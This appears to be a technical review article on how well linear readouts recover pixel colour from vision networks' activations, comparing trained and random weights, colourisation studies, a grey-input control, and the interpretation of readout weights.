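Meituan's LongCat team ran a more conventional random-weight control in *LongCat-Next* (2026). The team trained a small decoder on the output of a pretrained ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, and again on the output of a ViT-B/16 with random weights. The pretrained version scored 21.86 decibels and the random version 30.52, so the random version's mean squared error was about a seventh of the pretrained version's. The team also tested a pretrained ResNet-50, which scored 20.88 decibels, but not an untrained one.

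Both studies compared trained and random weights in SigLIP 2 or ViT-B/16, which are not convolutional networks. The LongCat decoder was also nonlinear, so a linear readout might give a different gap.

### Residual connections as a route for pixel detail

Both teams attribute the result to residual connections, the additions that let each block correct its input instead of replacing it. After L blocks, the output is

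x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁) + … + F_L(x_{L−1})

where x₀ is the embedded image, xₗ is the output of block l and each F is a block's correction. The original x₀ is still one of the terms in the sum at the last layer.

Whether a readout can recover x₀ depends on the corrections added to it. Suppose x₀ contributes a variance of 1 to some channel, and the corrections are uncorrelated with x₀ and add a variance of v. A linear readout from that channel alone then recovers x₀ with an R² of 1/(1 + v), which is 0.91 when v = 0.1 and 0.10 when v = 9. A correction could even equal −x₀ and remove it from the channel. Residual connections can therefore carry pixel detail forward, but training can lead the blocks to obscure or erase it.

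Another explanation from the LongCat team is that a random transformer's output resembles noise, which may be easier for a decoder to turn back into an image. Measuring the size of the corrections and their correlation with x₀ would help test the residual account.

The route is much less direct in ResNet-50 because a ReLU follows each addition. For example, adding a correction of −0.5 to 0.3 or 0.1 gives a negative value, which the ReLU sets to 0, so the difference between the two is lost from that channel.

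A bigger obstacle comes at the start of the second, third and fourth groups, where the grid shrinks. The shortcut around each group's first block can't copy its input there, so it applies a 1 by 1 convolution to every other position across and down, skipping three quarters of the positions. After three such steps, the shortcuts alone connect the 7 by 7 grid to only 49 of the 3,136 positions in the 56 by 56 grid. Colour from the other positions has to pass through the ordinary convolutions. ViT-B/16 keeps the same grid throughout, so its shortcuts skip no positions.

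Badger failed to recover the dalmatian from the deep layers of an untrained ResNet-50, which is consistent with this. The result showed no sign of the large advantage that random weights had in ViT-B/16. An untrained ResNet-50 could still score well with a shared colour readout, because the readout has to recover only one colour per grid position, which is less than Badger's search had to recover.

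Residual connections can't be the only reason that colour survives random weights. VGG-19 and AlexNet have none, yet He, Wang and Hopcroft recovered photographs from every convolutional layer of an untrained VGG-19, and Hermann and Lampinen read colour perfectly from an untrained AlexNet. Many random filters applied to the same patch give many different weighted sums of its values, and a readout can combine these to undo much of the mixing. He, Wang and Hopcroft also replaced VGG-19's usual pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each window, with averaging, which passes on some information from every position.

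### Lost colour and re-encoded colour

When a trained network scores lower than an untrained one, training may have discarded colour information, or it may have re-encoded it so that a simple readout recovers less. Comparing a linear readout with a strong nonlinear decoder can help distinguish the two. Suppose the linear readout scores 0.90 on the untrained network and 0.70 on the trained one. If the strong decoder scores 0.95 on both, training has re-encoded the colour. If it scores 0.95 on the untrained network but 0.72 on the trained one, training has probably discarded the colour, or at least made it unrecoverable by any decoder the researcher can fit.

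The clearest evidence of re-encoding comes from VGG16's early layers. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) measured how much single channels reveal about the average brightness of the region they cover. Training greatly reduced this information in the first layer. The positive and negative weights in a trained filter tend to nearly cancel, so the filter responds to differences within a patch and hardly at all to its overall brightness. Random weights in a 3 by 3 filter are less likely to cancel. Yet Spiridonov and colleagues found that a linear map from all of the trained layer's channels recovers the image patches almost perfectly, so training made brightness hard to read from a single channel without removing it from the layer.

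Colour seems to undergo a similar change. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) found channels that one hue excites and another suppresses in trained networks, but none in networks with random weights. A readout can combine such channels to recover colours, so their appearance during training is not evidence that the network loses colour information.

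The evidence that colour information is actually lost is stronger in deep layers. Even a nonlinear decoder scored far lower on the pretrained ViT-B/16 than on the random one, so if the colour information is still there, its encoding is too complex for that decoder to read. *DINO-Tok* (2025) likewise concludes that the last layer of DINO, a family of pretrained transformers, lacks information needed to reconstruct pixels, because DINO's training suppresses variations in appearance.

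Spiridonov and colleagues compared linear decoders with much wider nonlinear ones in 20 cases on single convolutional layers. The trained-minus-random gap had the same sign with both decoders in 18 cases, and typically differed by only 0.01 between them. If training had mainly re-encoded the input in a nonlinear form, the wider decoder should have closed more of the gap.

However, a gap in R² does not reliably show which encoder keeps more information. In the test on small black-and-white patches, where the exact amount of information was known, a linear decoder correctly identified whether a task-trained or a random encoder kept more in only 67.8 per cent of comparisons, while the best possible decoder was right in 90.1 per cent. VGG16's gap of −0.029 is therefore poor evidence that its trained filters discard information.

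The training task also affects how much colour remains readable. When Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify shapes or textures, a linear classifier identified colour less accurately than before training, though still above chance. Colour remained readable in networks trained to classify it. This is the most direct evidence that training can make colour harder to read linearly in ResNet-50, although the networks were trained on a few thousand artificial images rather than ImageNet.

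In a smaller experiment, *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) trained small fully connected networks to find the main colour of a red and green checkerboard and then point left or right to the target of that colour. The networks needed the colour to choose a direction, but not afterwards, and a nonlinear decoder found almost no colour information in the last layer. When the networks were first trained to report the colour, some of this information remained after they had learned to choose a direction. The smallest network's last layer had only three units, so it had much less room for irrelevant information than ResNet-50 does.

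Comparisons between pretrained models support the same conclusion. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) found better reconstructions from models trained on purely visual tasks. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) tracked how closely the activations of eleven models matched human-like gradations of colour. All but the two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, lost this match towards the output.

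Training on ImageNet classification can lead a network both to keep colour information and to discard it. Colour helps to tell an orange from a lemon, but the random colour changes in ResNet-50's training favour features that vary little with small shifts in tint. Its deep layers may therefore keep broad differences in hue that separate classes while losing the exact shade of each pixel.

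## Colour that is in the input and colour that must be inferred

A readout may colour a banana yellow because the activations carry the yellow of the photograph (retention), or because they indicate only that a banana is there and the readout has learned that bananas are yellow (inference). With colour photographs as input, both can contribute. To test inference alone, the experimenter gives the network a grey copy of the photograph, or the photograph with a patch hidden, and has the readout predict the original colours.

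The table gives the best prediction one could hope for in each case.

| Object | Colour photograph | Grey copy | Colour photograph with a patch of the object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe banana | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Red car | Red | A dull average of car colours | Red |
| Banana painted blue | Blue | Yellow | Blue |

The readout predicts yellow for the ripe banana whether the input is in colour or grey, so only the car and the painted banana can separate the two tasks. If the readout predicts brown for the red car when the input is in colour, the activations have lost the red or hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. The same prediction from a grey copy isn't evidence of a flaw in the network, because a grey picture doesn't contain the car's colour. If the readout predicts yellow for the painted banana from a colour photograph, it is using the object's usual colour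 instead of the paint's. Yellow is also wrong for those pixels when the input is grey, but it is the right inference to make because bananas are usually yellow.

Hiding a patch is a different test from turning the whole image grey. The rest of the car is still red, and activations at the hidden patch's position have receptive fields that reach well beyond the patch. The predictor may therefore score well only because colours continue across a surface, a clue that the grey copy removes.

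### Colouring grey photographs with hypercolumns

The best-known use of hypercolumns for colour is to infer it from a grey image. In 2016, Larsson and colleagues built a system to colour black-and-white pictures. They started from VGG16 with its ImageNet weights, removed the classification layer, and averaged the first layer's filters over red, green and blue so they would accept a single grey channel. They then trained the network to classify grey photographs for one more pass through ImageNet.

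The hypercolumn joined the grey input to all 15 remaining layers, including two fully connected layers of 4,096 channels each, for a total of 12,417 numbers per pixel. These went into a hidden layer of 1,024 units, from which the system predicted two 32-bin histograms for each pixel, one for hue and one for chroma, the strength of the colour. It copied the brightness from the input.

| | Larsson and colleagues | Linear readout from a frozen backbone |
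|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Trained further, first on grey classification and then on colouring | Unchanged |
| From hypercolumn to colour | Hidden layer of 1,024 units | Weighted sum |
| Output | Histograms of hue and chroma | One value each for red, green and blue |
| Brightness | Copied from the input | Predicted |

Nearly all of the score comes from copying the input's brightness, which the system never has to predict. On 1,000 validation photographs, leaving the picture grey gave a PSNR of 22.98 decibels, and the full system reached 24.45. If the colours had a variance of 0.05, R² would rise from about 0.90 to 0.93. Results on inferred colour therefore mean little without the grey picture's score for comparison.

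Larsson and colleagues also tried smaller stacks. The colour error in the last column covers two colour differences, each divided by brightness.

| Layers in the hypercolumn | PSNR (decibels) | Colour error |
|---|---|---|
| None (picture left grey) | 22.98 | 0.343 |
| Last fully connected layer | 24.19 | 0.324 |
| Both fully connected layers | 24.22 | 0.323 |
| Fifth convolutional group and above | 24.38 | 0.307 |
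| Fourth convolutional group and above | 24.45 | 0.302 |
| Input to fifth convolutional group | 24.13 | 0.306 |
| All | 24.45 | 0.299 |

Removing the input and the first three groups of layers did not lower PSNR and raised colour error very little. In a retention test, the input and those early layers almost guarantee a high score. Here the last layer alone supplied 1.21 of the 1.47 decibels gained, although it is far too coarse to follow an object's outline. We would expect this if guessing a colour depends mainly on recognising the object. The evidence is somewhat weak, because training also adjusted the backbone, so the remaining layers may have learned to do what the removed ones did.

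When Larsson and colleagues started VGG16 from random weights instead of ImageNet-trained ones and trained the whole system on colouring alone, it reached 24.25 decibels, only 0.20 less. The system's scores therefore reflect what a VGG16 can learn from a million colour photographs much more than what classification training had left in its activations.

### Why guessed colours turn grey

A readout that minimises squared error tends to predict the average of the plausible colours, as in the earlier example of the red or blue car. This happens all the time with a grey input, and the average tends towards grey because colours on opposite sides of the colour wheel cancel. The Lab colour space separates lightness (L) from two colour axes, a (green to red) and b (blue to yellow), with grey at zero on both. Suppose, for example, that a car is equally likely to be a red at (a, b) = (60, 40), a blue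 at (20, −60) or a green at (−50, 40). The average is (10, 7), which is about 12 units from grey, whereas each real colour is more than 60 units away.

Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Colorful Image Colorization*, give a second cause of greyish predictions. Walls, clouds, pavement and dirt fill so much of most photographs that nearly grey pixels outnumber strongly coloured ones by orders of magnitude. Grey is therefore a good guess when a model can't identify what is in the image.

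Histograms avoid the averaging, at least at first. Zhang and colleagues divided the a and b axes into 313 bins and trained a network to give each bin a probability. The penalty was the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true bin. If a car is equally likely to be red or blue, the best prediction gives each colour a probability of one half, and the penalty is 0.69 whichever is true. Giving any probability to purple would raise the average penalty. A histogram can therefore represent a car that is red or blue but not purple, which a single value can't.

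Producing a picture still requires turning the histogram into one colour, which brings back the old problem. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, the average gave a sepia tone, and the most probable bin gave vivid colours that could change abruptly, such as red splotches on a bus. They compromised by sharpening the histogram before averaging it. Larsson and colleagues also tried drawing a colour at random from the predicted histogram, which scored 21.41 decibels, worse than leaving the picture grey. A random draw from the correct distribution has twice the expected squared error of the distribution's average, which lowers the score by 3.0 decibels. This is close to the 3.04-decibel gap between the random draw and their best method.

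A prediction with a better pixel score can have less believable colours. Zhang and colleagues tested believability by showing people a real photograph beside a recoloured one and asking which was fake.

| Training | People who picked the real photograph as fake | Per-pixel colour score |
|---|---|---|
| Picture left grey | Not tested | 89.1 |
| Squared error | 21.2% | 91.2 |
| Histogram | 25.2% | 91.6 |
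| Histogram, with extra weight on rare colours | 32.3% | 89.5 |

The most convincing version was barely more accurate than leaving the photograph grey. A later system, *PixColor*, by Guadarrama, Dahl and colleagues, allows for the ambiguity by generating several colourings of the same photograph. *Multimodal Image Colorization* (2026) still calls the task fundamentally ill-posed.

On a set of six kinds of scene, Larsson and colleagues' system had a colour error of 0.211, against 0.285 for grey pictures. When they also gave it the overall mix of colours in the true photograph, without saying where each belonged, the error fell to 0.165. So a fair part of the error came from ambiguity about which colours the scene contained, rather than from poor recognition, and no better reading of the activations could have resolved it.

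Multinomial logistic regression is a linear way to predict the histogram from a frozen backbone's activations. It computes one weighted sum per bin and converts the sums into probabilities. With 313 bins and the 3,904 channels of the ResNet-50 stack, it would have about 1.2 million weights. Its score would show whether the activations narrow down the possible colours, even where those colours average to grey.

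### Withheld channels as a way to learn features

If colouring a grey banana requires recognising bananas to some extent, then training a network to colour pictures might teach it to recognise things. Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) tested this idea in *Split-Brain Autoencoders*. They split AlexNet into two halves with no connections between them. One half predicts a photograph's colour from its lightness, and the other predicts its lightness from its colour. Together, the halves process the whole photograph, but neither can solve its task by copying its input.

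For comparison, they trained an ordinary autoencoder, which receives all three channels and must reproduce them, so it is trained to retain its input. They then froze each network and fitted a linear classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes to each convolutional layer. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Training task | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 16.9 | 14.1 |
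| Reproduce all channels | 12.9 | 18.5 | 11.5 |
| Predict lightness from colour | 11.6 | 22.6 | 19.2 |
| Predict colour from lightness | 12.5 | 32.4 | 32.0 |
| Both, in separate halves | 17.7 | 35.4 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet labels | 19.3 | 44.2 | 50.5 |

At layer 5, the autoencoder, which had learned to keep everything in its input, scored lower than an untrained network, while the split network, which had learned to predict missing colour, scored more than twice as high. The loss function explains little of this difference. The split network predicted histograms, but a version trained with squared error, as the autoencoder was, still reached 32.3 per cent. Using two networks instead of one does not help much either, since a pair that both predicted colour from lightness scored 31.3 per cent.

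The choice between histograms and single values mattered more in a deeper network. In *Discovery of Visual Semantics by Unsupervised and Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Larsson (2017) trained VGG16 to colour pictures and then retrained it to label each pixel with an object class. The network scored 48.0 on labelling when it had first learned to predict single colour values with squared error, and 52.9 when it had learned to predict histograms. Histograms had improved the colouring itself by only 0.2 decibels. Larsson argues that reducing a histogram to one colour loses much of its advantage, and that this step isn't needed when the network is only used to learn features.

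### Colour knowledge in frozen encoders

Since 2025, several groups have asked what frozen networks imply about missing colours. All of the work below used transformers.

Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) ran the most careful test, in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*. They collected up to five pictures each of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, such as bananas, and labelled each kind with one of ten colours. They averaged a frozen network's activations over the whole picture and fitted a linear classifier to predict the colour from the average. The pictures were in colour, in grey, or in grey with histogram equalisation, which spreads the brightness levels out evenly and was used because brightness alone can hint at colour. Always answering "white", the most common label, would be right 14 per cent of the time.

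| DINOv2 model | Colour | Grey | Grey, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (22 million weights) | 71.1% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| Base (86 million) | 77.0% | 48.6% | 43.8% |
| Large (304 million) | 79.4% | 51.0% | 46.0% |
| Giant (1.1 billion) | 80.6% | 51.8% | 48.0% |

Four other networks of about the base size scored between 40 and 42 per cent on equalised grey pictures. CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images paired with text, had no clear advantage over networks that learn from images alone, so learning the usual colours of objects, such as yellow for bananas, does not seem to depend on text.

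Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva made the test strong by putting all pictures of a given object in either the training set or the test set. The classifier therefore could not learn "banana means yellow" from grey bananas. It had to find something that grey bananas share with grey lemons and daffodils. With an ordinary split by photograph, the test would not show whether the activations encode the colour of bananas. The activations might only identify the fruit, and the classifier might have learned from its training examples that bananas are yellow.

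Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva also ran half of the painted-banana test. They took pictures from *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), which shows 575 objects in their usual colour and in an unlikely one, such as a blue strawberry, and turned both versions grey. A classifier for the painted colour did hardly better than always giving the most common answer, so the grey conversion had removed that colour. A classifier for the usual colour did clearly better than that baseline on both versions. They didn't run the other half of the test, in which the strawberry stays blue and its painted and usual colours conflict.

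The colour guesses also followed object recognition, even when the recognition was wrong. In the later layers of four of the five networks, the guess matched the typical colour of the object class assigned by a second classifier in about 55 to 65 per cent of cases. The link is loose, and some networks became worse at predicting colour in their last layers while still improving at recognising objects.

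*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* comes closer to predicting pixels. Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted a single matrix that turns SigLIP 2's activations for a patch of a grey picture into its activations for the same patch in colour, then passed the result to a decoder trained on colour photographs. The decoded pictures had the right colours for skin, grass, trees, sky and animals of a uniform colour. Since the map is linear, this is good evidence that some colour inference needs only a weighted sum. But the results are example pictures without a score, and the nonlinear decoder may have added some of the colour.

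Results that look like pure retention may also involve inference. With colour photographs as input, *Beyond Color Geometry* compared how well linear classifiers name the colour of the main object and of the background. With networks trained with text, the classifiers did better on the object than on the background by 12 to 14 percentage points, and with masked autoencoders by 2 at most. Training with text may favour the object's own colour, or it may help the network recognise the object, from which the classifier infers part of the colour. Repeating the test with grey input would help to decide between these explanations.

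### The grey-input control

The control for a pixel-colour readout follows from all this. Take the same backbone, the same photographs and the same split, and run everything twice, once with the colour photographs and once with grey copies repeated in all three channels. Fit a readout each time, with its own standardisation and its own λ. The target is the same in both runs: the original photograph's colour differences, red minus green and blue minus yellow. Brightness has to stay out of the target because the grey copy contains it. Then

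retained colour = R²(colour input) − R²(grey input)

If the score is 0.80 when the network sees colour images and 0.30 when it sees grey ones, the predictor explains 30 per cent of the colour variance without colour in the input, and a further 50 per cent depends on colour that the network received and passed on. A second baseline, fitted to the grey pixel values without the network, shows how much of the 0.30 comes from brightness alone. In the DINOv2 models, evening out the brightness lowered the score by about 4 to 5 percentage points.

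The difference can overstate or understate how much colour a layer retains. It understates it where colour is predictable. If every banana were the same yellow, both readouts would predict that yellow correctly and the difference would be zero, even for a layer that had kept the colour perfectly. So the difference measures only the retained colour that can't be inferred from the rest of the picture.

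The subtraction can also overestimate how much colour the network retains, because grey photographs are unfamiliar to a network trained on colour. Zhang and colleagues found that VGG16's accuracy fell from 68.3 per cent on colour photographs to 52.7 on grey ones, then rose to 59.4 when Larsson and colleagues' system had coloured the grey ones. The colouring can't have added information about the particular photograph, so a good part of the original drop must come from VGG16 handling grey pictures badly. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) reports a larger drop for VGG-M, an older related network, whose error rose from 27.5 to 51.1 per cent. If a network fails to recognise the grey banana, it can't infer the banana's colour, and the subtraction then counts as retained some colour that the same network might have inferred from a colour photograph.

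Training the backbone further on grey photographs, as Larsson and colleagues did, would reduce this problem but would change the network under study. A better remedy is to keep colour in the input but break the link between colours and objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) lists two ways to suppress colour when testing what a network relies on: turning the picture grey, and shuffling its red, green and blue channels. Suppose we use the second, giving each photograph one of the six possible channel orders at random, and the readout has to predict the shuffled colours. The average of the three values at each pixel stays the same, and each value is equally likely to end up as red. Given only the grey average, the best guess for red minus green is therefore zero. Knowing that the object is a banana no longer helps, so any score above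 zero must come from colour in the input. Shuffled photographs are also unfamiliar to the network, but this would lower the retention score, whereas the unfamiliarity of grey photographs would inflate it.

The distance that activations move when a photograph loses its colour doesn't show how well colour can be read from them. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) found a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between CLIP's whole-image summaries of colour and grey copies, and took this as a sign that colour plays a limited role. But a regression can put large weights on a small, reliable change, as in the earlier example of the faint red-minus-green activation. A large change also may not encode colour. *Structure-preserving Feature Alignment for Old Photo Colorization* (2025) found that VGG16's features for structure also shift when a picture turns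 grey.

A variant of the hue-shift test proposed earlier takes almost no extra work. The readout trained on the colour photographs is applied, unchanged, to the activations from the grey ones. If it predicts a yellowish colour for a grey banana, it was relying partly on the object. This would not show that the network itself links bananas with yellow, because the readout could have learned that link from the bananas in its training photographs.

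*Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* avoids this problem. The experimenters trained a classifier on brain activity recorded while three monkeys looked at red, green and yellow gratings, then applied it to activity evoked by grey pictures of strawberries, watermelon, cabbage, kiwi, bananas and corn. In several visual areas, it picked the typical colour more often than the one in three expected by chance. The gratings contained no objects, so the classifier could not have learned from them which colour goes with which shape, and the connection must have been in the brain activity. Fitting a readout to ResNet-50's activations for plain coloured patterns, then applying it to grey photographs, would test the network in the same way.

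## What a feature's weight in the readout says about the feature

A fitted readout predicts each colour as a sum of contributions from single channels. A channel's weights do not necessarily show the colour of the feature it detects, because the weights are fitted to make the whole sum accurate, and a channel can improve the sum even if its feature has no colour of its own.

### A predicted colour as a sum over channels

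For one pixel, the readout computes

(red, green, blue) = b + h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₃₉₀₄w₃₉₀₄

This is the earlier formula for all three colours at once, so each w is a set of three weights and b holds three constants. Suppose b is (0.45, 0.44, 0.40). A channel with weights (0.10, 0.02, −0.05) and an activation of 2 adds (0.20, 0.04, −0.10). A second channel has an activation of 1, so it adds its weights unchanged, (−0.04, 0.03, 0.01). If every other channel is at zero, the predicted colour is (0.61, 0.51, 0.31), a light brown.

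The first channel always shifts the predicted colour along the same line, between more red with less blue and the reverse, and its activation sets how far. Its weights therefore describe a shift in colour rather than a colour. The size of each channel's contribution also depends on which activation counts as zero. After standardisation, zero means an average activation. A channel with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 then has a value of −0.5 wherever its original activation is zero, so it subtracts half its weights from the predicted colour of those pixels. Rewriting the formula in terms of the original activations moves that amount into the constant, which changes how much each channel contributes but not the predicted colours.

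Contributions can also cancel. Shu (2026) studied this for class scores instead of colours in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* The study edited the background texture in photographs of pets and split the change in a convolutional network's output into contributions from 512 channels. In 248 of 444 photographs, the single channels reinforced one another overall, yet the group with positive weights and the group with negative weights partly cancelled. For example, if ten channels contribute +1 each and five contribute −1 each, the total is 5. This is a little more than fifteen contributions with random signs would typically give, so the single channels reinforce one another overall. But as two groups they contribute +10 and −5, which cancel substantially. An account of which channels made a pixel brown would also depend on how the channels were grouped.

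### A dog-ear detector and a red-green edge detector

A deep channel might respond to dogs' ears of any colour. If it were the only channel in the readout, its weights would be the slope of colour on activation, and they would be brownish if most dogs in the training photographs were brown. The brown would come from the dogs in the photographs, since the channel responds equally to black and white ears. In the full stack, the channel's weights may not be brownish, because earlier channels supply most of the ear's colour and the regression uses the ear channel only to correct their errors. If the earlier channels tend to make fur too yellow, the ear channel gets bluish weights.

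A channel that responds where red on the left meets green on the right would depend entirely on colour. But a shared readout gives the pixels on both sides of the edge nearly the same contribution, and these pixels are red about as often as green. If this channel were the readout's only input, its weight for red minus green would therefore be close to zero.

Real networks learn filters like this. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) predicts that networks trained to match altered copies of the same photograph will learn filters with striped patterns in brightness, blue–yellow or red–green, and finds such filters after training on ImageNet. The stripes of a red–green filter cancel over a patch of uniform colour. Neuroscientists call cells that behave this way double-opponent. These cells respond strongly to colour patterns but weakly or not at all to a solid colour,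 as *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* explains.

### A large weight on a channel without colour

A channel can also get a large weight while carrying no colour information. Suppose the readout has to predict a single colour value c from two channels:

channel 1 = c + s

channel 2 = s

Here s is shading, which is unrelated to c. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 gives c exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Channel 2 gets as much weight as channel 1, although on its own it is no use for predicting the colour. If c has a variance of 1 and s a variance of 4, channel 1 alone gives an R² of 0.2, and adding channel 2 raises it to 1.

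*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the same example for brain recordings, with a heartbeat in place of the shading. In another example from the paper, a channel with no information about the target gets twice the weight of the informative one. Statisticians call such a channel a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) names lighting as a possible suppressor in image classification.

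A suppressor's weight also depends on its scale, according to a general formula in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). If channel 2 recorded the shading at a tenth of its strength, its weight would be −10. Standardising the channels removes this dependence, but the two weights become about 2.2 and −2, so channel 2's weight is still large.

### Turning weights into patterns

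Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction that describes how each channel varies with the readout's output. For a single output ŷ, it is

pattern = Σw / Var(ŷ)

where w is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of the pattern is the slope of one channel on the predicted colour, so it runs in the direction of reverse predictivity, from colours to activations. In the shading example, channel 1 has a variance of 5, channel 2 has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The calculation gives

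channel 1: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1

channel 2: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The output is c itself, with a variance of 1, so the pattern is 1 and 0. The correction has removed the suppressor.

With three outputs, the formula multiplies by the inverse of the outputs' covariance matrix instead of dividing by one variance. This matters for red, green and blue because they are correlated. Suppose the readout is perfect, each colour has a variance of 1, and each pair has a correlation of 0.9. For a channel that copies red, the full formula gives (1, 0, 0), while dividing by each colour's own variance would give (1, 0.9, 0.9), which looks almost like a brightness channel.

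Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on simulated recordings from 64 channels, made up of 10 per cent signal, 60 per cent distractor and 30 per cent noise. The raw weights of a linear classifier correlated only 0.44 with the signal's true distribution over the channels. A penalty on squared weights, as in ridge regression, raised this to 0.76. The corrected patterns and the plain covariance between each channel and the target both reached between 0.96 and 0.99.

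The plain covariance did so well because, for a regression without a penalty, it equals the corrected pattern up to a common factor. A researcher who wants to know which channels vary with colour therefore doesn't need a readout. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) similarly criticises the corrected pattern for depending on the weights only through the predictions. If a third channel were an exact copy of channel 1 and the readout gave it a weight of zero, its entry in the pattern would still be 1. A researcher who wants to know how the readout combines the channels therefore needs the weights.

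Another option is to remove the correlations between channels before fitting, since weights and patterns agree when the channels are uncorrelated. However, this usually replaces the channels with mixtures of them. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) compared several such methods on a two-channel suppressor problem, and only partial regression removed the suppressor's influence.

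### Duplicate channels and strong penalties

Ridge regression adds a difficulty of its own, because it spreads weight over channels that carry the same information. Suppose k identical standardised channels each predict a colour perfectly, with a slope of 1. Ridge regression gives every copy the same weight,

N / (kN + λ)

where N is the number of pixels and λ the strength of the penalty. With a small λ, one channel on its own gets a weight of nearly 1, and each of ten copies gets about 0.1. A small weight may therefore mean that a channel has many near-duplicates, not that it says little about colour.

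A strong penalty can also spoil the correction. In the shading example, with the channels left unstandardised and λ equal to the number of pixels, the weights shrink from 1 and −1 to 0.36 and −0.29 and no longer cancel the shading completely. The corrected pattern becomes 4.3 for channel 1 and 1.9 for channel 2, so the shading channel seems to carry colour. Haufe and colleagues warn that, in general, noise left in the output makes channels that carry the noise appear in the pattern. Using the true colours in place of the predicted ones solves the problem here. The covariance of each channel with the true colour c, divided by the variance of c, is 1 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2, whatever the penalty.

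### Weights from a single photograph

Fitting a readout to a single photograph makes the readout's weights even more specific to what is in the picture. Suppose the ear channel has an activation of 1 on the ears and 0 elsewhere. In a photograph of a black dog, the ears have a red value of 0.1 and the lawn behind them 0.3, so the channel's weight for red is −0.2. If the dog is white, its ears have a red value of 0.9 and the weight is +0.6. Pooling equal numbers of ear and lawn pixels from both photographs gives a weight of +0.2. All three weights depend on the colour of the lawn as well as the colour of the ears.

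The memorisation described earlier is also much easier when fitting to one photograph, because ResNet-50's last grid then has only 49 positions for its 2,048 channels. The resulting picture might look impressive, but it would be little evidence of what the channels encode. Fitting to thousands of photographs averages out the coincidences in each scene, although regularities such as dogs often being brown remain.

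### Other ways to find a channel's colour

Other methods measure a channel's relation to colour directly. The table gives the results one would expect for the two imaginary detectors.

| Measurement | Dog-ear detector | Red-green edge detector |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected pattern | Brownish, if most dogs in the photographs are brown | Near zero for red minus green |
| Average of the strongest-activating patches | A brown ear | Red beside green |
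| Loss of activation when those patches turn grey | Small | Nearly total |
| Response to solid colours | Weak | Weak |
| Response to red-green stripes | Weak | Strong |

The grey test separates the two detectors most clearly. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) applies it to a convolutional version of CLIP. It takes the 100 ImageNet patches that activate a channel most and measures how much the activation changes when the patches are made grey. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* instead averages the strongest patches into one picture and measures how far its colours depart from the line between black and white in colour space. This measure is less reliable, because a channel that responds to vivid colours of every hue has a greyish average and so gets a low score.

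The images that activate a channel most strongly account for only a small part of its effect on the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set ResNet-50's channels to zero one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. On average, the 0.2 per cent of images that activated a channel most accounted for 1.5 per cent of its total effect, and the top 10 per cent accounted for 31 per cent. In the first convolution, the top 0.2 per cent accounted for 0.3 per cent of the effect.

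One channel in the last group responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Its strongest responses alone would suggest that the channel predicts white, but a linear readout has to use the same three weights for the snow and the animals, so the weights might be a compromise that fits neither well.

Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) compares where a channel is active with pixel labels, including colour names. Oikarinen and Weng point out that it tries to explain only the highest 0.5 per cent of a channel's activations at single positions. The method would also have trouble with the edge detector, whose active region is half red and half green and so matches neither label well.

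The lowest activations can be informative too. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used a computer model of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex to find the images that excited each neuron most and those that suppressed it most. For neurons with graded responses, the exciting images alone would show only half of what each neuron encodes. In a convolutional network, this comparison has to use the values before the ReLU, because the ReLU sets the values for all the suppressing images to zero.

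Feature visualisation uses an image search like Mahendran and Vedaldi's, aimed at a chosen activation or mixture of activations. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) used it to map InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier. The paper took activations from one random position in each of a million photographs, arranged similar ones near each other, averaged them in small groups and made an image for each average. In a middle layer, round foods and fruit were arranged mostly by colour, with lemons, oranges and figs in different places, which suggests that colour visibly affects the activations for fruit. But the atlas shows only combinations of activations that occur in the sampled photographs, and some of the colours in its images may not come from the activations, as in the earlier searches.

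Measurements of colour tuning depend less on chance because the experimenter chooses the stimuli. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* calls a channel colour-opponent only if some colours push its response above a baseline and others push it below. High responses alone can't establish opponency. An earlier study cited in the paper found channels excited by two roughly opposite hues, but did not identify which colours inhibited them. A linear readout could miss such a channel because the opposite hues would average out in the readout's weights.

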